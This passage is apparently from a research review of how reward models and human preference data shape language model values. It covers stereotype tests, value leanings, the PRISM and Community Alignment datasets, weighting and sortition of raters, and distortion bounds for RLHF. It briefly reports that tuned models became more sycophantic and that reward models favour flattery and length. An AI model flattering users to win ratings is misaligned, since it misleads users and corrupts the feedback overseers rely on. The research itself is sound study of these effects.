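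*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a lean towards secular values in the six models it tested. The researchers had GPT-4o write pairs of answers on opposite sides of statements from the World Values Survey, an international poll that places people on one scale from traditional to secular values and another from survival to self-expression. With no information about the user, the models preferred answers that gave less importance to God, national pride and respect for authority. They also leaned towards self-expression, but less strongly. The largest group of survey respondents in the study, 41%, fell on the traditional and survival sides of the two scales.

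Only two of the six models were reward models trained on preference data, both from the Chinese company Skywork. The other four were general-purpose models, such as GPT-4.1 Mini, prompted to act as judges. Skywork's ratings can't explain a lean that appears in all six. The test also used only 24 conversations, all written by GPT-4o, which may have argued the secular side better.

These models responded to information about the user more than Elle's did. The best of them chose the right answer about 75% of the time when given a full profile with some 200 statements of the user's values, and over 99% of the time when given only the relevant statements. But when the user's values favoured one answer and their preferred style favoured the other, all six models tended to choose the answer in the preferred style. Other superficial features also affect scores. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026)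 found in *One Bias After Another* that five strong reward models still had biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence.

### Stereotypes that cancel out in the total

Elle also tested the seven reward models for stereotypes with two older datasets. In BBQ, a model reads a short scene and answers a question about the people in it, sometimes with too little information to know. Two of the models, Beaver and DeBERTa, favoured the stereotyped answer, while two others favoured "unknown". All seven did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups, such as women. StereoSet offers ways to continue a text. After "My professor is a Hispanic man", the stereotyped continuation is "He came here illegally" and the opposing one is "He is a legal citizen". UltraRM preferred the stereotype for every demographic group, and LLM-Blender did so for racial groups. Prompting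 with a demographic identity made LLM-Blender and Beaver more likely to prefer stereotyped text, and DeBERTa less likely.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested newer and stronger models on 2,123 StereoSet pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the anti-stereotypical sentence higher, converted from the log-odds they published:

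| Reward model | All pairs | Gender | Occupation | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 49 | 36 | 42 | 57 | 60 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 46 | 33 | 39 | 54 | 54 |
| INF-ORM-70B | 47 | 37 | 39 | 56 | 56 |
| InternLM2-7B | 59 | 48 | 52 | 67 | 67 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 45 | 36 | 40 | 50 | 58 |

Skywork-8B looks almost perfectly neutral overall, but only because its preference for stereotypes about gender and occupation offsets its preference against those about race and religion. The religion figures are uncertain because they rest on 78 pairs. The gender and occupation results are firmer. Of 16 reward models in a wider pool, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes, 12 preferred occupational ones, and none showed the opposite preference for either. Seven models leaned toward racial stereotypes and seven leaned against them.

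A reward model that avoids stereotypes can also end up preferring irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most among these five, scored an irrelevant sentence above a stereotyped but coherent one in 56% of pairs. But when Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to continue the text, that figure fell to about 13%, and the model preferred stereotypes overall.

WinoGender, another gender test, gave different results. It changes only the pronoun ("he", "she" or "they") in sentences such as one about a technician telling a customer how to pay. Skywork-8B scored the male version above the female one in 73% of pairs, Eurus-RM-7B preferred the female version, and ArmoRM-8B was almost exactly balanced. Yet ArmoRM-8B had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet, so passing one of these tests is little evidence that a model will pass the other.

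Neither Elle nor Ghazaryan and Dönmez tuned a language model with these reward models to see whether the stereotypes carried over. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that stereotypes do carry over in image generation. Optimising images against reward models reinforced gender and racial stereotypes, disproportionately sexualised female subjects and reduced demographic diversity.

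### How much to blame on the raters

When two reward models learn from the same ratings in the same way and still differ, the raters can't have caused the difference. They therefore didn't cause the gap between Llama and Gemma on agency and communion. The base model may also explain some of the pattern in stereotypes. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data reduce racial and religious stereotypes but not gender and occupational ones. They also found that models ranking higher on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, avoided racial and religious stereotypes more, but this link disappeared among models from the same base-model family. The family predicted stereotype avoidance better than the ranking did, so the preference data may account for less of the reduction than the link suggests.

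Preferences that the reward models share are harder to trace to a source. A preference for gender stereotypes that appears across many base models could come from the raters, but it could also come from the base models, which learned from overlapping collections of internet text. Some of the ratings also came from AI models. InternLM2-7B's training data mixed human and AI-generated comparisons, and INF-ORM's developers used GPT-4o to label how much better each preferred response was.

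Christian and colleagues found that more data narrows the gap, which shows that ratings influence these values. But they never measured what the raters thought of agency and communion, so we can't tell from their results whether Llama overrates freedom, Gemma underrates it, or both are wrong. Swapping one dataset for another made little difference, but they didn't choose the datasets to represent people with different values. To isolate the raters' influence, researchers would have to keep the base model and the candidate responses fixed, collect ratings from populations whose values are known to differ, and compare the resulting reward models.

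Even a skew that comes from the ratings may not reflect the raters' beliefs. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues found that reward models gave words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", some of the lowest scores as answers to the "greatest thing ever" question. They suspect that such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected responses in the training data. If so, raters who consistently rejected hateful text could have trained a reward model to penalise any mention of the groups that text targeted.

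## PRISM: recruiting raters worldwide and weighting them to match a population

To find out how raters' backgrounds affect tuning, researchers need ratings linked to the people who gave them, which few public datasets provide. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected such ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. All of them came from Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay, and took part in late 2023.

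Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted AI to behave. Then 1,396 of them talked to chatbots, usually in six conversations: two about any topic they chose, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models from a set of 21 answered each opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings.

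Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so participants applied their own standards rather than a company's. However, they could choose only among answers from the 21 models.

### Who took part

The British and American samples had at least 300 people each, the minimum for a sample matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Some imbalance remained, and the researchers partly corrected it afterwards. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas to keep the regions similar in size and to balance men and women where possible. Without quotas, most of the participants would have been Europeans and North Americans.

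A sample that matches the census on three traits can still differ from the population in others, such as education, religion or politics. The full dataset leans towards white, Western and educated people. Everyone in it also spoke fluent English, used the internet and had signed up for paid online tasks. Those conditions exclude far more people in Mexico than in Britain, and the Mexicans who qualify may have little in common with other Mexicans. So although PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, they don't form a representative sample of each one.

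### Do groups differ in taste or in topic?

Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models from the combined ratings, then recalculated the ranking for particular groups. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when the ranking used only Americans' ratings. A small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven among those in Africa. Some of this movement could be noise, because the top ten models were hard to tell apart in random samples of 100 participants. Rankings also varied by subject. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial matters and poorly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

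PRISM also tests what happens when one group picks a model that others have to use. Training a model for each group was beyond the project, so the study had random panels choose a favourite from the 21 existing models and checked how everyone else had rated it. In the US sample, smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the population rated poorly. Panels of 100 men chose models that served the population worse than those chosen by mixed panels of 100. Panels of 100 white people chose models that served the population as a whole better than the mixed panels' choices did, but served non-white people worse.

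When the most popular model in the US sample appeared beside three others, participants picked it 45% of the time, which is short of a majority but above the 25% expected by chance.

Groups might rate models differently because they have different tastes or because they talk about different things. Kirk and colleagues give the example of men asking more about aliens, a subject on which GPT-4 might be weak. Men would then score GPT-4 lower than women would, even if both would judge any given answer the same way.

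People's backgrounds predicted their topics to some extent. The researchers sorted most of the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted who raised each one. Of these links, 11% were statistically significant, at a threshold where chance alone would produce about 1%. For instance, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region. But in 84% of the clusters where several people sent almost identical messages, the senders were at least as diverse as a random draw. These clusters averaged fewer than four messages each, so this is evidence about a small part of the dataset.

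Better evidence of differing tastes comes from 40 cases in which different people happened to rate the same answer to the same message, so topics can't explain the differences in their scores. The gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 35 points. When one person received identical answers from two or more models, the gap averaged only 6. Three people asked whether God exists, got the answer "yes", and scored it 71, 17 and 17.

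Still, many of the 40 cases were greetings. Three people gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 1, 24 and 100, which hardly reflects a clash of values. Some people may also score everything high or low, and Kirk and colleagues say their data can't separate this habit from real differences in satisfaction. Preference tuning usually uses only which answer a rater scored higher, so a 35-point gap may overstate the disagreement that affects training. The researchers give no overall figure for how much of the difference between groups comes from topics, and they acknowledge that their experiment with panels can't separate the effect of topics from that of tastes.

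### Inviting the same people back

If people want different things, a model tuned to each person's own ratings should please them more than one tuned to everybody's. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this in September 2025 with 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which:

| Model | Chosen after first answer | Rating after conversation, relative to generic |
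|---|---|---|
| Personalised tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Personal details in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The generic model was the chatbot version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For pooled tuning, the researchers trained it further with DPO on all the PRISM ratings. Personalised tuning added a short learned code for each participant, which the model read before the message. The fourth model had no further training, but its instructions either gave the participant's demographic details or summarised their preferences.

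The personalised model beat the pooled one by only about 1.5 points out of 100, so most of the improvement came from tuning on everyone's ratings. The experiment can't show whether the diversity of the pool helped, because it didn't include a model tuned on the same amount of data from a narrow pool. Such a model might have done just as well. Some of the improvement also came from longer answers. First answers from the tuned models averaged 355 characters, against 306 from the generic model, and every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. Adjusting for length shrank the pooled model's lead considerably, while the personalised model kept a significant one. The tuned models were also more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, and participants rewarded both traits.

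The small benefit of personalisation could mean that people want much the same thing, or that PRISM has too few ratings per person to show how they differ. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 of the original ratings and found evidence for the second explanation. People differed consistently in how much they favoured long answers, for example, but their individual tastes were hard to estimate from a median of six conversations each. Information about the person improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 for a better model of the pool's shared preferences.

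Simulated raters didn't solve the problem either. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant and hold its own conversations with the four models. It ranked the models in the same overall order as the participants did, but picked the favourite of the person it was playing only 32% of the time, not far above the 25% expected by chance.

### Weighting a lopsided pool

Developers who need one model for a whole population can correct an unbalanced pool after the fact, as pollsters do, by giving more weight to raters from underrepresented groups. Suppose that a population consists of two equal groups, but 90 of the 100 raters come from group A:

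| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 50% | 50% |
| Raters | 90 | 10 |
| Share preferring response X to Y | 40% | 80% |
| Weight per rater (population share ÷ pool share) | 0.56 | 5 |

In the population, 60% prefer X, but only 44 of the 100 raters in the pool do (36 from group A and 8 from group B), so the wrong response wins. Applying the weights gives 36 × 0.56 + 8 × 5 ≈ 60 out of 100, which matches the population. Tuning would magnify the difference between the weighted and unweighted results. With β = 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to write either response, the tuned model would write X about 8% of the time without the weights and 98% with them.

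The drawback is that half of the result now depends on ten people. If each rater is a random member of their group, the standard error of the weighted share is

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 \times \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{90} + 0.5^2 \times \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{10}} = 0.068$$

or 6.8 percentage points. Group B's term accounts for 86% of the variance. The unweighted share has a smaller standard error, 4.8 points, but it centres on the wrong number. A pool with 50 raters from each group would have had a standard error of 4.5 points and needed no weights.

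Statisticians often express this loss of precision as an effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 36, so the hundred raters give about as precise an estimate as 36 equally weighted ones. If group B had only two raters, each would represent a quarter of the population, the effective sample size would drop to about 8, and the standard error would rise to 14 points.

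Weighting also assumes that the group B raters in the pool resemble the rest of group B. It cannot correct for the absence of groups with no raters, such as people in PRISM's countries who speak no English.

### Drawing a representative panel by lot

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried to make PRISM's raters represent American adults. They used sortition, which means selecting people by lottery under quotas. Organisers of citizens' assemblies choose members this way, and Coyne demands something similar for raters who hold authority. Each panel of 145 had to match the US population on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, to within a tenth of each target share. The quotas applied separately, so a panel could have enough women and enough graduates but too few women graduates.

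Many different panels can meet such quotas. The algorithm, called LEXIMIN, assigns each panel a probability so that the rater least likely to serve has as high a chance as possible, then does the same for the next least likely, and so on. Sana and colleagues used this lottery in two ways. *Hard Panel* training draws one panel and uses only its members' ratings. *Soft Panel* training keeps everyone's ratings but weights each rater by their probability of selection.

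In the two-group example, a panel of ten from each group would always include every group B rater, while each group A rater would have a one-in-nine chance. The selection probabilities therefore have the same nine-to-one ratio as the pollster's weights. The general rule is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i\right] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \pi_i L_i$$

where $S$ is the panel, $k$ is its size, $\pi_i$ is rater $i$'s probability of selection, and $L_i$ is the training loss averaged over that rater's comparisons. The left side is what Hard Panel training minimises, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, and the right side is what Soft Panel training minimises. Any single panel is noisier, though. The 20-person panel in the example has a standard error of 10 points, against 6.8 for weighting all 100 raters.

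Sana and colleagues tuned three Llama base models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using DPO. They compared five versions of each:

| Version | Raters | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 (weighted) | 57,750 |
| Full PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| Base model, no tuning | none | none |

To judge the five versions, the researchers used 75 principles for AI behaviour from an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 broadly representative US adults had proposed and voted on rules. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the five versions' answers to each question five times.

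At all three model sizes, the versions ranked in the order shown in the table. With 8 billion parameters, the Hard Panel model beat the Full PRISM model 61.8% of the time and the US-sample model 57.6% of the time. The Soft Panel model beat Full PRISM only 52.0% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.6% to 53.4%.

Hard Panel did much better than Soft Panel, which is odd because the two have the same objective on average. Better representation of the population can't easily explain the gap, but repeated training on the same comparisons might. Every tuned model trained for the same number of steps, which meant two passes through the full dataset but about 20 through the Hard Panel's and 12 through the US sample's. The fewer comparisons a dataset had, the better its model did. Sana and colleagues retrained the two small-dataset models for fewer steps, so that their parameters changed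 about as much as the others', and the order stayed the same with slightly smaller gaps. Even then, the Hard Panel model trained on each comparison about 12 times. A model trained on data from 145 raters picked without quotas would have shown how much the small dataset contributed, but none of the five versions was trained this way.

Another possible explanation is chance in who was selected for the panel. The researchers trained on a single panel, and their confidence intervals reflect variation in GPT-5.2's rankings, not variation between panels. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members belonged to PRISM's US study group. It would be surprising if a panel mostly from other countries represented American values better than 230 people from the US sample.

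Comparing Soft Panel with Full PRISM is cleaner, because both used all the data. But Soft Panel also weighted raters equally before applying the demographic weights, while Full PRISM gave more influence to people who supplied more preference comparisons. Demographic weighting may therefore account for only part of the gain, which was small.

### Can one reward serve a divided population?

Members of even a perfectly representative panel will disagree, and standard preference tuning fits one reward to all of them. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how much this can lower average utility. They assume that each person gets a utility between 0 and 1 from every response, that utilities are comparable between people, and that the aim is to maximize the average. Each person chooses between responses by their own Bradley–Terry formula, with $s\,(u(A) - u(B))$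 in place of the reward gap, where $u$ is that person's utility and $s$ measures how reliably people choose what they like better. (The paper calls $s$ β, but it is not the earlier penalty coefficient.) *Distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the tuned model's average utility, in the worst case, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

In an example with $s = 10$ and two responses, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 to 20% of people, while A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.1 to the other 80%. The average utility is 0.20 for A and 0.08 for B, so the model should write A. Almost all of the minority choose A, but so do only 27% of the majority, whose preference for B is weak. A therefore wins only 41.5% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores B higher. Hard optimisation then gives an average utility of 0.08, when A would have given 2.5 times as much.

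Comparisons lose this information because they record strength of feeling poorly. At $s = 10$, someone whose utilities for two options differ by 0.5 picks their favourite more than 99% of the time, so doubling the gap to 1 barely changes the data. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about $s/2$, even with unlimited data. With no limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, RLHF's worst-case distortion is between roughly $s$ and a multiple of $s^2$.

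With such a limit, the worst case grows exponentially with $s$. The proof uses three responses, A, B and C. Most people love C, like A a little and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority love only B. C appears in nearly all the comparisons, so the rewards for A and B depend almost entirely on how often each beats C. B beats C slightly more often because of the minority who love it, so it gets the higher reward. The starting model almost never writes C, and the limit prevents tuning from changing that, so the tuned model writes B rather than A. At $s = 10$, a minority of 2 people in 10,000 is enough for this to happen, and the tuned model can deliver about 1/500 of the utility it would by writing A.

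Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, avoids this problem. It compares responses with each other rather than scoring them one by one, and looks for a model whose answers would win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other model within the limit. Its distortion is at most about $s/2$.

Haghtalab also co-wrote a reply with Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They keep the average-utility goal and the Bradley–Terry model of choice but analyse a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. They trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses people compare and those the starting model writes. In what they call a representative regime, the distortion is on the order of $s \times B$, ignoring logarithmic factors. $B$ is an upper limit on the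 logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its probability under the starting model. When the two distributions match, the distortion is on the order of $s$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

The two results are compatible, since Gölz and colleagues had not settled the matched case and their three-response example requires an enormous mismatch. Which result matters more depends on where the comparisons come from. Developers who collect ratings on their own model's answers are close to the matched case, but researchers who reuse a public dataset may not be. Sana and colleagues, for example, tuned Llama models on PRISM answers that 21 older models had written.

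The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the model in the matched case as nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. The formal guarantee is weaker, because distortion on the order of $s$ can still mean a large loss when $s$ is large. In the matched case, RLHF does reasonably well compared with other methods that learn from the same kind of data.

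Both papers also judge a model by its average, which can hide who bears the loss. In the two-response example, a model with perfect distortion would always write A, and 80% of people would get nothing from it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) instead examines how the loss arises between one participant or group and another.

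## Community Alignment: representative raters shown a narrow choice of answers

PRISM's ratings cover only the answers that the models wrote, however carefully researchers recruit or weight the participants. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a chatbot to comfort them through their faith, while others would want secular advice about giving themselves time to heal. If all four candidate responses are secular, the ratings can't show how many people wanted a religious one.

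### What people chose

To find out how often this happens, the researchers had to measure the values in an answer. As in *EVALUESTEER*, they used the two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from *traditional* values, which stress religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, to *secular-rational* values, which stress reason and individual autonomy. The second runs from *survival* values, which put economic and physical security first and go with low trust and tolerance, to *self-expression* values, which include gender equality, acceptance of foreigners and gay people, environmental protection and a say in political decisions. In a pilot study, about 200 people in each of five countries wrote some of their own preferred chatbot answers, and these two dimensions distinguished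 their preferences especially well.

For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample was nationally representative by age, gender, education and region, and the American one also by race. The researchers chose 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom". Each participant saw a random 20 of them and picked one of four short answers to each.

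Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four answers, one of which was its default. For the others, the researchers asked it for different perspectives on a value dimension, then selected and labelled three by hand, usually one from each end of the dimension and a balanced one. The traditional answer about talking to a mother recommended obedience and gratitude, while the secular-rational one treated the conversation as a problem to analyse and solve. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two dimensions above, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism.

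Participants scored 1 for choosing a secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a balanced one, and 0 for a traditional or survival one. Their score on each dimension was the average across their choices. In all five countries, the scores centred near 0.5 but spread widely in every direction. The countries barely differed, although countries differ clearly on Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions when people are asked about God or abortion. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is because their prompts were mundane and non-political. If so, a country's average on a values survey poorly predicts which everyday chatbot answers its people will prefer.

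The main analysis left out all cases where participants chose the default answer. Llama's default answers usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so counting them would have given those values two of the four options. But participants in every country chose the default more often than the 25% expected by chance. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%.

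The default answer's popularity may have little to do with values. When the prompt asked how to change a flat tyre, the survival answer promised a step-by-step guide but contained no steps, and the self-expression answer suggested that the job could be meditative. Only the default explained how to do it. When the researchers restored the default choices, the scores moved towards self-expression. Many people in every country still scored on the survival side, and the scores remained balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

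Leaving out the default also makes each person's scores very imprecise. Of the 20 prompts an American saw, about 14 concerned the two dimensions. If the default won 61% of those, only five or six choices remained, or roughly three per dimension. Averages of three choices would vary widely even if everyone had the same values, so the survey probably overstates how much people differ.

### What the models wrote

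Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several versions of Gemini. Newer models have since replaced all of them. The models answered as they would for an ordinary user. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the balanced one that people had seen and judged which was more secular-rational or more self-expressive. On the hand-labelled survey answers, GPT-4o was right 80% to 84% of the time for the first dimension and 88% to 91% for the second, depending on the language.

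In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression sides. The researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that 41% of people scored at or above both. They describe the models' answers as aligned with only 41% of human preferences.

The 41% figure needs careful interpretation because each person's score is based on only a few choices. Suppose the lowest model score on each dimension was 0.5, and a participant picked at random among the three labelled answers, with three choices counted on each dimension. They would have a 40% chance of scoring at least 0.5 on both. So the 41% doesn't show that the other 59% of people hold settled values that no model serves. Each model's score also averaged many more answers than a person's did, which makes the models look more uniform than people.

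The direction of the models' lean is better supported, since people's scores centred near the balanced answer and nearly all the models' scores fell to one side of it. But the judge may have exaggerated the lean. It normally had to classify an answer as one side or the other, even if the answer had nothing to do with values, and a plain factual answer may count as secular-rational just because it doesn't mention religion. The judge was also tested on short answers selected to be clearly different, which are easier to classify than ordinary ones.

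Other evidence that models give similar answers doesn't depend on these two dimensions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 prompts from real users that had no single correct answer, and found that different models often responded in very similar ways.

The models can express other values. Their lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival answers. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare base models with their post-trained versions, so their results can't show whether the lean came from the original training text or from later tuning. Typicality bias may have contributed, if earlier raters rewarded familiar answers. In that case, one round of ratings would narrow the choice of answers for raters in the next.

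### Asking for answers that differ

Developers usually produce candidate responses by running a model several times on the same prompt, with some randomness in the choice of each token. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Each run is independent, so a secular first answer doesn't make a religious second answer more likely. With this method, on average, only 15% of four-answer sets included an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because different wording can express the same values.

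Zhang and colleagues propose *negatively correlated sampling*, in which one kind of answer appearing in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this by asking one model to write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%, even though the instruction doesn't mention either dimension.

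Independent runs would need many more answers to get the same coverage. If a set of four has a 15% chance of including a traditional answer, and that chance is the same for every prompt, each answer has about a 4% chance of being traditional. A rater would then have to read about 23 answers to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one.

### What tuning learned from each set

The researchers next tested whether this variety matters for tuning. They took 6,071 opening prompts from PRISM, set aside 608 for testing, and gave each prompt three sets of candidate responses. The first set came from independent runs of Llama 3.3 70B. The second was PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models older than, and different from, the 21 in the survey. The third came from Llama when it was instructed to give diverse responses.

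No human raters took part. GPT-4o chose the answer in each set that best expressed a given value, such as traditional values, as if it were a rater who cared about nothing else. The researchers then tried to teach Llama models that preference in four ways:

- Prompt steering puts ten prompts and their chosen answers in the model's instructions, without any training.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the chosen answers.
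- DPO follows that imitation stage.
- GRPO, also applied after imitation, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

GPT-4o also judged the results. The table shows how often it found that the adapted version of the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, expressed the target value better than the original did. A figure of 50% means no change. In each cell, the first number is for PRISM's original answers and the second is for the diverse set.

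| Method | Traditional | Secular-rational | Survival | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 51 → 53 | 50 → 54 | 49 → 43 | 55 → 77 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56 → 70 | 50 → 57 | 61 → 74 | 52 → 77 |
| DPO | 56 → 81 | 53 → 70 | 62 → 81 | 63 → 96 |
| GRPO | 58 → 83 | 50 → 64 | 65 → 80 | 54 → 88 |

All three training methods learned every value better from the diverse set. Even secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured, became easier to learn. This fits what Bhatia and colleagues found about responses that differ in values. Prompt steering was much less reliable and did worse on survival values with the diverse set.

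Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say that all the methods fail with ordinary candidate responses. With PRISM's answers, which came from many models, DPO reached 62% for survival values, compared with 51% when the answers came from independent runs of Llama alone. Using many models therefore added some useful variety, but much less than asking one model for varied answers.

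The DPO results are the clearest evidence in the table. The prompts, the judge and the penalty coefficient β stayed the same, so the improvement must come from the candidate responses. The GRPO comparison also changed β, from 0.4 with PRISM's answers to 0.1 with the diverse ones, so the lower β may account for some of GRPO's improvement. The researchers used the higher value because models trained on PRISM's answers otherwise answered "no" to almost everything.

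The experiment tested whether a model could learn the rater's preference through tuning, whatever it was, so using GPT-4o as both rater and examiner is less of a problem than it sounds. But GPT-4o applied one criterion throughout. Human raters also care about accuracy, length and tone, so their choices would give a much weaker signal about values.

The experiment also measured only how strongly the answers expressed a value, not whether people would like them. The "traditional" answers in these sets are Llama's approximation of what traditional people want, and may differ from what those people would write themselves. Negatively correlated sampling may also have a drawback by Oko and colleagues' account, because it is designed to move the compared answers away from what the starting model writes.

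Zhang and colleagues regard their negative result as stronger than their positive one. If ordinary candidate responses miss two dimensions as broad as these, they probably miss others too. But the diversity instruction's success on these two dimensions doesn't show that it will bring out every difference that matters to people.

### The dataset and its raters

The researchers then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. In each comparison, a rater chose one of four answers. In the first turn of a conversation, three answers came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was Llama's default. In later turns, all four came from negatively correlated sampling. The researchers instructed raters to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might want.

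About two-thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people rated the same set of answers, so researchers can see how opinion on those answers divides. This was mostly impossible with OpenAI's InstructGPT data. The median rater made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM.

These raters are a separate group from the survey's 15,000 participants and are less representative. A data-labelling company recruited them. The researchers aimed to match the people who use generative AI in each country, rather than all adults, but did not achieve even that. In India, 69% of the raters were men. People over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. Everyone had to know some English because the instructions were in English, whatever language they rated in.

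To reduce the imbalance, the researchers ran a second round of recruitment and selected a subset of 2,215 people, balanced within each country by age, gender and ethnicity. They could not balance education and warn against treating the subset as fully representative. Of the Americans in it, about three-quarters had completed some form of post-secondary education, and 34% placed themselves on the political left, compared with about 15% on the right.

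The choice of prompts also limits the data. About 69% of the conversations opened with a prompt that the researchers had prepared using Llama, which they had instructed to avoid politics, human rights, and physical and mental health. A prompt about grief would probably have been excluded too. Values might matter a great deal on such subjects, but raters could raise them only in the prompts they wrote themselves.

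*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reward model could learn what distinguishes one rater from another, using English-language data from 200 of the dataset's raters. It split each person's reward into a part that everyone shared and an individual part. The shared part predicted unseen choices with about 67% accuracy, three percentage points better than an existing reward model. Adding the individual part made no detectable difference to accuracy (a change of −0.07 percentage points, with an uncertainty of 0.19), even though the dataset has varied answers and many comparisons per person.

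Chen and colleagues attributed a similar result in PRISM partly to the small number of conversations per person. That explanation works less well here, because the raters supplied a median of 225 pairs each. The method could also find strong individual preferences. On artificial data in which simulated people wanted opposite things, a person's own reward predicted their choices about 40 percentage points better than someone else's did. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed preferences that are weaker or that the reward model represents differently. Still, nobody has yet shown that the varied answers in Community Alignment let a model learn lasting differences between the raters.

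## Repeated ratings: whether raters' answers are stable preferences

Reward models may struggle to learn lasting differences between raters because some ratings don't express a lasting preference. Raters have to choose even when they don't care about the choice, and training treats every choice as information about what people want. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check what ratings mean before deciding how to combine them.

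The argument draws on sixty years of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer only to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

People also have *constructed preferences*, which they build on the spot from whatever the question makes prominent. For example, they choose differently when they hear that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that it has a 10% mortality rate.

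Raters may also interpret the same question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may have stable preferences, but counting their votes together combines answers to two different questions.

### From no opinion to a settled one

Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings on a spectrum from no information about values to a great deal, and suggest a way to recognise each kind:

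| Kind of rating | What lies behind it | How to detect it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Score changes when the rater sees the same item later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement based on whatever stands out | Score changes with wording that leaves the meaning the same | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
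| Measurement artefact | Confusion, carelessness or a flawed task | Choice changes with the order of the answers, or an obvious failure scores well | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps still forming | Score is stable, and fits the rater's related views and actual choices | Train on it |

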